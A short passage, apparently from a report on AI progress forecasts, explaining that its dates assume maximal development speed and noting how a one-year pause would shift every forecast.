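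These dates assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible. The group made this condition explicit in August, after finding that some of its forecasters had allowed for government intervention and others had not. By then, as Nguyen and Fithian note, the prospect of slowing AI development had become front-page news in the United States. A one-year pause at the start would add 12 months to every forecast in the tables above, and we can't estimate the likelihood of such a pause from past rates of progress.
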